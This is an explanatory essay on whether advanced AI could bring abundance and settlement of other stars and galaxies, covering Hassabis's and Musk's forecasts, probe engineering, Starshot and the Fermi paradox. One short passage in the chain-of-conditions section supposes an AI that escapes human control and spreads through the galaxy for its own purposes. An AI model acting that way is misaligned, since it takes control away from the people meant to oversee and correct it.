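# Space settlement and human flourishing after advanced AI: the optimistic vision, its conditions and its critics

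## What is the promised future?

Some people who build artificial intelligence expect it to end material scarcity and carry civilisation from Earth to other stars. Engineers, novelists and philosophers worked on parts of this idea long before any significant AI existed. Its best-known recent version comes from Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2025 he told *Wired* to expect an "era of maximum human flourishing" in which "we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". He added, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030." *Fortune* reported the interview in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025).

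Hassabis hedged this more than the headlines did. He had been describing artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an AI system with all the cognitive abilities people have. He said it might cure terrible diseases, lengthen lives and find new sources of energy, and that the flourishing would follow "if that all happens". *Fortune*'s headline included the year but left out both the "if" and the "begin". It is unclear whether he meant that the whole era would begin in 2030 or the voyages in particular. The era depends on AGI, which he put five to ten years away, so it would begin in the earliest year he expected AGI to arrive.

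Hassabis has given other dates. When Perrigo (2025) asked him for the best case a few weeks earlier, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, he answered that on "the optimistic view" people would be travelling the stars in about ten years. He reasoned that if AI helps to solve fusion, batteries and superconductors, energy will cost next to nothing. People could then desalinate seawater and also split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Cheap rocket fuel would open up space and let people mine asteroids. Hassabis calls the resulting economy "radical abundance", meaning that AI has made most goods, energy and medicine plentiful. But he also told Perrigo that the infrastructure for asteroid mining would take decades to build, which is hard to reconcile with starflight in ten years.

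By February 2026, Hassabis expected the golden age to arrive slightly later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, quotes him expecting it in ten to fifteen years, between 2036 and 2041. This time he said humanity would eventually "explore" the stars. In July 2026, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was probably "only a few short years away" and that resources might stop limiting human progress. The essay doesn't mention the stars, but it was written to propose an American standards body for testing powerful models, so the omission may have more to do with his readers than with any change of mind.

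Hassabis said more to his biographer. In *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), he complains that people lack ambition when they imagine the world after AGI, and compares that world to the Culture, the civilisation in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reproduces the passage. According to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, the Culture owes its freedom from scarcity to the Minds, which are sentient and overwhelmingly resourceful AIs. Citizens can ask a Mind for anything or tell it to stop listening, and no Mind ever harms a person. People there live well because machines far cleverer than they are look after them. In the passage, Hassabis mentions asteroid mining, fusion and hydrogen from seawater, but not who is in charge.

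Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, likes the same novels, and SpaceX's landing ships are named after Banks's starships. In July 2026 he gave *The Economist* a long interview. In the magazine's account, republished by Hindustan Times as *Elon Musk’s vision of the future*, he predicts that AI may surpass the sum of all human intelligence within five years and that robots will help bring "amazing abundance" within ten. Addeh (2026), in *Elon Musk Predicts Money Won’t Be Relevant in 10 Years*, quotes his conclusion that money therefore "won't matter in 2036". SpaceX's long-term goal is still a colony on Mars. But when the interviewer remarked that Mars no longer seemed to be his overall ambition, Musk replied, in the paraphrase of Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), that Mars had only ever been a means to the real mission of preserving human consciousness and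 carrying it into the far future. AI is now part of any plan for doing so.

These promises differ on when the future begins and who goes. Hassabis has variously dated the start of the era to 2030, about 2035 and around 2040. Musk's date of 2036 is for abundance on Earth, and he gives no date for his far future. Hassabis's "we" suggests people, though he has not said in what form. Digital minds, which run on computers, might count as Musk's "human consciousness", whether they were copied from human brains or built from scratch. In Banks's novels people and machines travel together, with the machines steering.

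Hassabis and Musk differ most over what would count as success. Hassabis wants flourishing, while Musk's stated aim is for consciousness to last. A galaxy full of miserable people would fail Hassabis's standard but arguably meet Musk's.

### An older hope

The idea that spaceflight and the best possible life go together is about a century old, and at first it had nothing to do with artificial intelligence. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903. He wanted rockets because, as he wrote in a 1911 letter, Earth is the cradle of the mind, but nobody can live in a cradle for ever. He belonged to a current of thought now known as Russian cosmism, whose founder, the librarian Nikolai Fedorov, taught that humanity's common task was to defeat death, raise the dead and find room for them on other worlds. Tsiolkovsky's 1926 plan for space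 travel includes individual and social perfection among its last steps, close to settlement around other stars.

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, turned the idea into an engineering proposal in the 1970s. He asked his students whether the surface of a planet was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation, and came to think it was not. In a 1974 article and later in his book *The High Frontier*, he proposed kilometres-long cylinders that would rotate to simulate gravity, with farmland and towns on their inner surface. Builders would get material from the Moon, and later from asteroids, and power from sunlight. O'Neill wanted ordinary families to live there, and thought the first could move in within decades using the technology of his own day. No such settlement was built, mostly because launches remained far too expensive.

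Meanwhile, other people had been working out what machines might do in space by themselves. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann showed in theory how a machine could build a complete copy of itself, instructions included. Later writers put his machine on a spacecraft. A *self-replicating probe* reaches a new star, finds an asteroid or a moon, builds copies of itself and whatever else its makers want, and sends the copies on to other stars. The attraction is how quickly the probes multiply. If their number doubles with each generation, one probe becomes more than 100 billion in thirty-seven generations, and 100 billion is a low estimate of the number of stars in the Milky Way. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an old civilisation would end up surrounding its star with solar collectors. A *Dyson swarm* is a very large number of these collectors, each orbiting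 separately, which together capture much of the star's light. The Sun gives off nearly twenty trillion times as much power as humanity now uses, so even a thin swarm would produce far more than all the power stations on Earth.

AI became part of this vision in 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the other limits of the human body, combined these ideas. The Extropians, a mostly Californian group of the late 1980s and 1990s, listed "boundless expansion" among their principles and meant it literally. The young Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known person warning that AI could kill everyone, ran a mailing list called SL4 for people who were not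 shocked by any of this. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rudolf and Florence trace the whole AI safety movement back to that list, whose members discussed and hoped for both an intelligence explosion and the colonisation of the universe.

They also note that, oddly, visions of what powerful AI might be good for got smaller as it came closer. They say this happened because many in the field came to think extinction so likely that they worked on little else, people in policy kept quiet about science fiction so as not to look weird, and progress in the technology drew attention towards concrete research. That may be changing. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Cave (2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia. He wants those visions to be humble, given the utopian disasters of the twentieth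 century.

### A chain of conditions

Apart from the dates and names, the promised future is a series of steps. Someone builds AGI, and it does what people want. It automates research and industry, and energy and materials become plentiful. Machines, and perhaps people, settle beyond the solar system. They build something good there, and everyone gets a share in it. Each step could fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

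The first step could fail because nobody manages to build AGI, or because somebody does and it pursues its own aims. Hassabis told Perrigo that he worries about bad actors getting hold of the technology and about keeping control of systems that improve themselves. He said nobody yet knows enough to quantify the risk of losing control. An AI that escaped human control might still spread through the galaxy, mining the asteroids and launching the probes for its own purposes.

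AGI might also arrive and change less than its builders hope, depending on how it is defined. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report by fourteen authors including DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, sets the bar at the performance of the median person over a very broad range of cognitive tasks. Hassabis sets a much higher bar, which is whether a system could have found general relativity with the information Einstein had. A machine could pass the lower bar and still be no use for inventing a fusion reactor. For that, the vision probably needs *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, which the report defines as a system that outperforms groups of thousands of human experts working for years. Legg and his co-authors think nobody can easily dismiss the possibility that it will arrive within the next decade or two. They also list possible obstacles, which Pethokoukis goes through: chips,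 electricity and money could run short, the gains from AI improving AI could fade, and frightened governments could halt development.

Superintelligence would not guarantee plenty. It could design a power plant, but people or machines would still have to mine and refine the materials, ship them and assemble the plant. Legg and his co-authors say that continued progress in AI would not make it certain that a superintelligence could build Dyson spheres, the older name for the swarm.

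A rich civilisation might also stay at home. The nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light-years away, and one *light-year*, the distance light travels in a year, is about 9.5 trillion kilometres. At its present speed, Voyager 1 would need some 75,000 years to travel as far as that star. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so even at the speed of light, settling all of it would take at least tens of thousands of years, and the journey could at most begin in 2030. Space is also expanding, which carries distant galaxies away too fast for anything leaving today to catch them. The region that something leaving Earth now could still reach is called the *reachable universe*, and it shrinks every year. Machines can bear such journeys far more easily than people, who need air, food and a reason to go, so the fourth condition could hold for probes but not for passengers.

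Even with plentiful energy and reliable engines, settlers could fill many worlds with lives that are dull, unfree or miserable. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill treats avoiding catastrophe and making the future good as separate tasks because civilisation can survive and still turn out far worse than it might have. The future could also be splendid only for the few who own its resources. Perrigo raised this concern with Hassabis, pointing out that somebody would still get rich from the asteroids.

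The probabilities in a chain like this one multiply, and people tend to underestimate how much this lowers the overall probability. The numbers in the table are invented, not forecasts, and each is above 50%.

| Condition | Invented chance, if everything above it holds | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI and it does what people want | 70% | 70% |
| It automates research and industry | 80% | 56% |
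| Energy and materials become plentiful | 90% | 50% |
| Machines settle other star systems | 80% | 40% |
| The result is good | 60% | 24% |
| Everyone gets a share | 70% | 17% |

Someone who finds each step likely should, on these figures, give the whole promise about one chance in six.

This calculation is easy to misuse. Each figure has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have worked, and a world where they have may be much better placed than ours to achieve the rest. If people had a superintelligence that did what they wanted, it could help them to govern well and to share. Raising the last two figures to 90% each nearly doubles the total, to 33%. Yudkowsky has criticised a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a writer makes almost anything seem impossible by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest-looking probability. Some steps may also be avoidable.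 For example, a small probe programme would not need radical abundance first.

In the table, the chance that machines settle other stars is 40%, and the chance that the whole promise comes true is 17%. The difference of 23 percentage points is the chance that machines settle other stars but the result is bad, or good only for some. On these numbers, that outcome is likelier than the promised one, even without counting cases in which the probes belong to an AI that nobody controls.

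## Could probes from Earth reach other stars and galaxies?

A spacecraft in empty space needs energy to speed up and slow down, but not to keep going, so a longer journey takes more time but not much more energy. This is why people who think about settling other stars often consider other galaxies too, even though Andromeda, the nearest large one, is some 600,000 times as far away as the nearest star. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) concluded that a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could launch a self-replicating probe to every galaxy it could ever reach, using about six hours of its star's energy output.

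### Six hours of sunlight

Nobody can build any of this yet, so Armstrong and Sandberg use a method known as exploratory engineering. They ask which machines known physics allows, and which of those future people could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to do deliberately anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task people can do. Living cells copy themselves and brains think, so the paper treats self-copying machines and artificial intelligence as plausible within the next few millennia. The method can show that such machines are possible, but not when they will be built.

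The payload is a *replicator*, the part of the probe that lands on an asteroid or planet and copies itself. In 1980 Robert Freitas designed one in detail from conservative parts. It weighed 500 tonnes and took 500 years to make a copy. Armstrong and Sandberg treat that weight as an upper bound and assume 30 grams in their main case, including the AI and the manipulator arms. The instructions would easily fit, since DNA can hold nearly 10²¹ bits per gram. To argue that the rest could be that light, they rely mostly on the example of the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns.

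The acorn is a weaker precedent than it looks. It lands in soil, with water, air and helpful fungi around it, and only has to make an oak, whereas a replicator would land on bare rock and eventually have to make mines, rockets and launchers. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that the replicator would carry tools that trees lack, such as lasers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry. They may be right, but a 500-tonne replicator is much easier to believe in.

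The probe carries no fuel for speeding up. Fixed installations near the Sun would launch it, such as coilguns (which fling an object along a line of magnetic coils) or lasers. There is no such installation at the other end, so the probe has to carry the means of stopping. The relativistic rocket equation gives the cost:

Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the change in speed, c the speed of light, u the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass before the burn and m₁ the mass after it. The function tanh creeps towards 1 without ever getting there, which keeps the rocket below the speed of light. Solving for the mass ratio gives:

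m₀/m₁ = exp[artanh(Δv/c) ÷ (u/c)]

Fusing deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, turns about 0.375% of their mass into energy. Armstrong and Sandberg set aside 5% of the rocket's mass for structure, which leaves an effective exhaust speed of 8.43% of light speed. For a rocket braking from 80% of light speed, the relativistic rocket equation gives a ratio of starting mass to final mass of exp(artanh(0.8) / 0.0843), or about 455,000. Landing a 30-gram replicator therefore takes about 13.6 tonnes at the start of the burn, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 15.

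A probe's practical speed depends on its fuel. An antimatter rocket with a starting mass of 3.2 kilograms could bring the same replicator to a stop from 99% of light speed. A fission rocket would need a starting mass greater than Jupiter's to do this, so Armstrong and Sandberg assume that fission probes travel at 50% of light speed.

Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending a probe straight to each galaxy, rather than settling one star at a time and building up strength before moving to the next, as people do in most stories about settling space. Stopping on the way would waste time while the expansion of space carried the target galaxies farther away, and launches take few enough resources that no probe needs to refuel. On arrival, the replicator builds its own Dyson swarm and sends probes to all the stars in its galaxy at nearly the same time. Two or three generations of probes would be enough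 to reach every star reachable from Earth.

Some probes would hit dust on the way. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive a blast of about 800 kilojoules, roughly that of a grenade. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram carries that much energy. They assume the probe folds up to present a front of one square centimetre, and estimate how many such grains lie in its path. If the average number of fatal hits is x, the chance of no fatal hit is e⁻ˣ, so it takes eˣ launches for one probe to arrive on average. For the furthest galaxies at 99% of light speed, x is about 3.4 and eˣ about 31, which they round up to 40. Slower probes don't go as far and can survive larger grains, so two per galaxy seem to be enough.

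A moving probe has kinetic energy of (γ − 1)mc², where γ is a factor that grows with speed and equals 1.667 at 80% of light speed. A 15-tonne probe at that speed has 9 × 10²⁰ joules, about as much energy as humanity now uses in a year and a half. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.52 billion probes and 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the swarm turns a third of that into useful power and the launchers waste half of what they receive, the probes get 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts. At that rate, supplying the energy takes about 21,600 seconds, or six hours, which is also the figure Armstrong and Sandberg give.

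| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Launch mass, 30-gram replicator | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Furthest galaxy reached (present distance) | 4.0 billion light-years | 7.6 billion light-years | 13.3 billion light-years |
| Galaxies reached | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion |
| Probes launched | 231 million | 1.52 billion | 165 billion |
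| Swarm's output needed, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Swarm's output needed, 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

### Which assumptions matter

In the bottom row of the table, which uses the replicator Freitas designed, each fusion probe weighs 250 million tonnes and the six hours become 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that even this is nothing on a cosmic scale. A stronger reply is that most of the mass and time comes from the speed, not the payload. A fusion rocket braking from 50% of light speed needs a mass ratio of only about 670. On the paper's own assumptions about the swarm and the launchers, sending 500-tonne replicators at that speed to all 116 million galaxies within reach would take about 200 days.

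The stars of our own galaxy are easier still to reach. A 500-tonne replicator sent at a tenth of light speed would weigh about 1,600 tonnes at launch with its fusion rocket. Sending one such probe to each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars would use about five weeks of the swarm's output, and the last would arrive in less than a million years. The case for reaching other stars therefore depends on having the swarm, the launchers, a fusion rocket and some kind of replicator, which needn't be as small as an acorn.

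Fast travel between galaxies has a much smaller margin for error. The mass ratio is an exponential, so halving the exhaust speed squares the ratio. If the fusion rocket's exhaust came out half as fast, stopping 30 grams from 80% of light speed would take about six million tonnes of fuel, roughly the weight of the Great Pyramid, and the six hours would become nearly three centuries.

Armstrong and Sandberg say their assumptions are least cautious for the fission rocket. They assume it reaches 90% of the theoretical efficiency, while current reactor designs could reach a little over 50%. At 50%, the probe would weigh about 3,500 tonnes instead of about 31. But the Sun produces so much energy that the launches would still take only about two days.

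The fuel also has to last for billions of years. Half of any stock of tritium decays in about twelve years, but it decays into helium-3, which also fuses with deuterium and releases slightly more energy than tritium does. Uranium-235 is a bigger problem, because on a flight of two billion years more than four-fifths of it would decay before the probe began to brake. A fission probe for distant galaxies would have to make its fuel on arrival from something that lasts longer, such as thorium.

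Dust worries Armstrong and Sandberg as much as rocket efficiency does. They say that if large grains were ten times as common as they assume, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The number of spare probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times the dust would raise it from 31 to 31¹⁰, or hundreds of trillions, for each of the furthest galaxies. Increasing the probe's frontal area from one square centimetre to ten would have the same effect.

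That narrow front is hard to accept for the fusion probe, because fifteen tonnes of material at the density of water behind one square centimetre would form a needle 150 kilometres long. With a front of one square metre, the probe would take around 3,000 impacts, each about as powerful as a grenade, on the way to its furthest targets, according to the paper's dust figures. It would have metres of fuel to absorb them, and Armstrong and Sandberg mention a light shield that could fly ahead and break up incoming grains. They haven't shown that two probes per galaxy would be enough, though the energy budget has room for a thousand times as many, which would take about eight months to launch.

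Armstrong and Sandberg's other large assumption is that humanity has a "collective burning desire" to colonise the universe. They admit this is socially unlikely, but assume it so that they can deal with the engineering separately. They later argue that colonisation doesn't require a consensus, because as a civilisation's energy supply grows, smaller groups within it could launch probes themselves: people who want to fill the universe with happy lives, space enthusiasts, religious movements, or dissidents who want to get away. Others might go first to stop them. This makes it plausible that somebody would try, provided that nobody stronger prevents it, and whether anyone would is a political question.

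### What delay puts out of reach

The galaxy counts in the table are finite because the expansion of space is accelerating. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains the limit by measuring distance against the galaxies themselves, as though they were marks on a stretching rubber band. Light leaving Earth today passes fewer marks in each successive billion years because the gaps between them keep growing, and it will never get past the galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord calls the region within that distance the "affectable universe". We can see regions that are now up to 46.4 billion light-years away, so less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe are within our reach even in principle.

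Slower probes could reach much less. A fleet at 99% of light speed could reach about half the volume inside Ord's limit, a fleet at 80% about a tenth, and a fleet at 50% between 1% and 2%.

Galaxies move beyond reach every year, but Ord (2020) calculates in *The precipice* that the annual loss is only about one part in five billion. A thousand-year delay would put one part in five million out of reach, and a million-year delay about 0.02%. Travelling at 99% of light speed instead of 80% multiplies the number of galaxies a probe could reach by more than five. So if waiting a million years produced a faster probe, waiting would be much better, at least if reach is all that matters. Whether delay would prevent lives that could have been lived in the meantime is a separate moral question.

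Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, even light won't be able to cross the growing gap between the Local Group and its nearest neighbours. But gravity holds the Local Group's 55 or so galaxies together, so they will stay within reach of one another.

All these figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which a constant "dark energy" drives the accelerating expansion of space. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model. If the expansion does not accelerate for ever, these limits might not apply.

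### Sails, dust and Starshot

Breakthrough Starshot, the closest thing to a real interstellar programme, had far smaller aims. The billionaire Yuri Milner announced it in 2016 and pledged $100 million towards a proof of concept. Lasers on the ground would shine 100 gigawatts of light at a sail four or five metres across, attached to a chip. The whole craft would weigh about as much as a paperclip. It would reach 20% of light speed in ten minutes and fly past Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, about twenty years later. It would have no way to slow down, so it could take pictures but couldn't build anything. If it weighed one gram, it would have about one five-hundred-millionth of the kinetic energy of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probe.

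The project led physicists to study what happens when a very thin object hits interstellar dust at very high speed. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) analysed the damage that gas and dust would do to such a craft. The expected damage to the sail is fairly small. According to *Relativistic Gas Drag on Dust Grains and Implications* (2017), gas atoms would pass straight through it, and each dust grain would punch a hole at most about twice the grain's width. Dust would have destroyed up to 1% of the sail by the time the craft reached Alpha Centauri.

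At that rate, though, dust would destroy most of a sail left open for four or five hundred light-years. *Propulsion of Spacecrafts to Relativistic Speeds Using Natural Astrophysical Sources* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about open sails and proposes closing them after acceleration. A closed sail should in principle be able to travel thousands of light-years without major damage.

Heavy craft are harder to assess. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) notes that no theory yet describes how a dust grain at close to light speed damages a solid target, since the grain behaves more like a droplet of plasma than a pebble. It suggests that a fast rocket would probably need a thick, massive shield in front. This is a problem for Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, which have no shield, though they had in mind the much emptier space between galaxies. They concede that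 launching directly from the Sun through the Milky Way's dust might not work, and suggest staging posts roughly ten thousand light-years outside the galaxy.

Starshot has stopped, at least for now. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* quotes its executive director, Pete Worden, as saying the team has put the programme "on hold" and is trying to pass parts of it to others. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose roadmap inspired the project, estimates that it spent about $4.5 million on some thirty contracts. The physicist James Benford, who led the team working on the sail, disputes this. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, Benford (2026) writes that the project paused in 2024 to reorganise and seek wider support, that nobody has cancelled it, and that the first phase cost about $25 million. Benford has an interest in defending his own work, but even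 his figure is only a quarter of what Milner pledged.

The two accounts disagree less about the technology. Both say the first phase found no fundamental flaw in the plan, and both describe how much is missing. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, Benford (2026) says the laser array would have to be about 100,000 times beyond the present state of the art in size and power. Lasers would also have to become hundreds or even a thousand times cheaper for the whole system to cost about $10 billion. According to Scientific American, researchers have combined tens of lasers in the laboratory, while the design calls for about 100 million. They have made the leading sail material only in pieces millimetres across, while the sail would need to be metres across.

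To send data back, a craft weighing a few grams would have to aim a laser at our solar system from more than four light-years away. The goal is to return 100 kilobytes, about the size of one small photograph, and the signal might take decades to arrive in full. A laser array powerful enough to launch the craft would also be a weapon, so other countries would have to agree to it or at least tolerate it.

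Lubin expects an actual starship to take thirty to fifty years of very hard work by many people. Benford thinks beam-driven sails are the only way to get a probe to another star this century. On either view, the first thing to reach another star system would be a camera on a chip that flies straight past, and on Lubin's estimate it would arrive well after the middle of the century. These estimates assume human engineers. AI might shorten the work considerably, but it could not shorten the flight, which takes twenty years at that speed, or the four years a signal needs to return.

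### If it's so easy, where is everybody?

The best-known objection to the idea that interstellar expansion is feasible is the *Fermi paradox*. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?", meaning alien civilisations. The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, many of their planets are older than Earth, and a civilisation with even slow starships could settle the whole galactic disc in 50 million to a billion years. If interstellar expansion were feasible, some civilisation should have done it already, yet nobody has found any sign of one.

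Armstrong and Sandberg aim to show that intergalactic travel makes the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, harder to explain. If probes can cross between galaxies, aliens from other galaxies should have been able to reach us too. By running their calculation backwards, they find that a civilisation setting out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of 2.6 million galaxies. With a start five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the figure rises to 388 million. They also think it implausible that every alien society would decline to expand, since a single dissenting faction in any one of them could do so.

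Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that there is no paradox. People who expect a crowded galaxy usually multiply best guesses for the factors in the Drake equation, such as the rate at which stars form, the share with planets, and the share of suitable planets where life starts. But multiplying best guesses ignores the uncertainty in each of them.

They show this with a toy example. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, which makes the chance per star one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 10⁴³. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, many times over, about 21% of the galaxies have no civilisations,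 because a few low factors in the same draw can make civilisations extremely rare.

The real uncertainties are much larger. Nobody knows how often life arises on a suitable planet, and Sandberg and colleagues think the possible rates span at least 200 orders of magnitude. When they put ranges like this into the Drake equation, the average number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, which is why people expect other civilisations to exist, but the median is 0.32. Their estimates give a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for the lack of any observed aliens raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6%, and the second to between 39% and 85%, depending on which observations they count.

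A fair objection is that the result depends heavily on the assumed range of 200 orders of magnitude. Sandberg and colleagues partly answer this with a second calculation, which randomly combines other researchers' published guesses for each factor. It uses none of their own views about the origin of life, yet it still gives a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe and a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, which is high enough that the lack of any sign of other civilizations isn't much of a paradox.

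Sandberg and colleagues' highest figures, 99.6% and 85%, come from the observation that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy. That observation tells us a lot about aliens only if settlement is feasible, so the result can't prove that it is. But it does weaken the objection. The silence could mean that interstellar travel is impossible, that civilisations destroy themselves first, or that life hardly ever starts. Because we know so little about how life starts, the silence mostly supports the last explanation. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that it is only very weak evidence that interstellar travel is impossible or that we will soon go extinct, though they say this would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the origins of life and intelligence to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

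Aliens may have expanded through space without our noticing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that automated industry might spread without being visible from afar, so the lack of a visible frontier is weaker evidence against expansion than people assume. One survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight, which rules out only the most conspicuous kind. The paper recommends looking for faint traces and for alien objects nearby, for instance in detailed images of the Moon. Armstrong and Sandberg agree that hiding would be easy, and suggest that a first civilisation might even leave probes everywhere to stop later ones from becoming conspicuous. Without such enforcement, nearly every civilisation that ever expanded must have stayed inconspicuous for this explanation to work, because we would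 notice a single conspicuous one nearby.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, accept that aliens expand fast and change everything they reach, and still explain why we see no sign of them. They start from the puzzle that we seem to have appeared very early. Suppose the path from dead matter to a technological species includes several hard steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than a planet lasts. The chance of completing n hard steps in time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. Hanson and colleagues take six as a middle value for n, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, compared with about ten billion for the Sun. In this model, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer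 than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues propose that expanding civilisations, which they call "grabby", will fill the universe fairly soon, and that no new species like ours can develop in space they have taken. Anyone who finds themselves in an empty region must therefore have appeared early, before that happened.

We don't see grabby civilisations because they travel almost as fast as the light we would see them by. Suppose one starts a billion light-years away and spreads at 90% of light speed. Ignoring the expansion of space, its first light reaches us after a billion years, and its probes arrive only 110 million years later. We could see it only during that interval, because soon after the probes arrived there would be nobody left here to look. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if grabby civilisations move at more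 than about three-quarters of light speed, an observer like us is more likely to see none than to see one.

The argument depends on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life, which many astronomers doubt because of flares and lost atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that the doubters assume life must follow a path like Earth's, and that life on ocean worlds, for example, would avoid most of these problems. They also assume that the present is a typical time for a grabby civilisation to begin, based on a single case, ours. Neither assumption is absurd, but the model's precise numbers deserve less trust than the explanation of why fast expanders would be hard to see.

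If the model is right, expansion is common, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. But if quiet civilisations are common enough that even one other has existed in our galaxy, the model implies that fewer than about one in 10,000 of them could ever expand, and our own odds would presumably be no better.

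Any descendants who did beat those odds would still have to share the reachable galaxies with other civilisations. Hanson and colleagues estimate that each grabby civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the 4.13 billion that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach if there were no other civilisations.

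## How much sooner could advanced AI make expansion possible?

Armstrong and Sandberg's launches need a Dyson swarm, which nobody has built. Advanced AI might bring such launches closer in two ways. It could speed up research into how to build fusion rockets and lightweight replicators. Or it could run an industry that grows without human labour, in which robots mine, smelt and assemble products, including more robots.

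Expansion depends on industrial capacity because it requires so much material. The collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would weigh 165 billion billion tonnes, half the mass of Mercury. At the rate the world now makes steel, producing that much metal would take nearly ninety billion years, more than six times the age of the universe. Factories that make more factories would help far more than even a perfect set of blueprints.

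DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* is mostly about research. Legg and his co-authors estimate that "effective compute", which combines the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the programs, grows about tenfold a year. Even if spending on chips stopped growing, they expect the cost of running an AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. They point out that AI has already written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

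But they also say that a digital researcher, however fast, has to wait for experiments to finish, and that there is a limit to how much anyone can speed up the manufacture of better chips. They leave forecasts about robotics out of the report.

They include Dyson spheres in a list of feats they don't take for granted, along with curing ageing and uploading human brains, but they aren't predicting failure. In *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, Pethokoukis suspects from the list that they think a superintelligence quite capable of such things. A Dyson swarm is arguably the least exotic item on the list, because it is mostly thin mirrors in very large numbers, while nobody knows whether uploading a brain is possible at all.

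### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg propose making their mirrors from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and about 70% metal. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would come to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. They think a much thinner film on a frame of struts would be enough.

Dismantling the planet takes an enormous amount of energy, but each load of material becomes collectors, which supply the energy to lift the next loads. Their assumptions are:

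- Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that falls on any collector ends up as useful power at the planet.
- A tenth of that power lifts material into space. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and refining, or is lost as waste.
- Half of the material is fit to make collectors.
- Turning material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.

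Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the loop. At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre of panels receives about 9 billion watts of sunlight. If the panels turn a third of that into useful power, they produce 3 billion watts, and a tenth of this, 300 million watts, goes to lifting material. Each kilogram needs about 9 million joules to escape Mercury's gravity, so the panels can lift 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of this material is usable, enough for about 670 square kilometres of new collectors.

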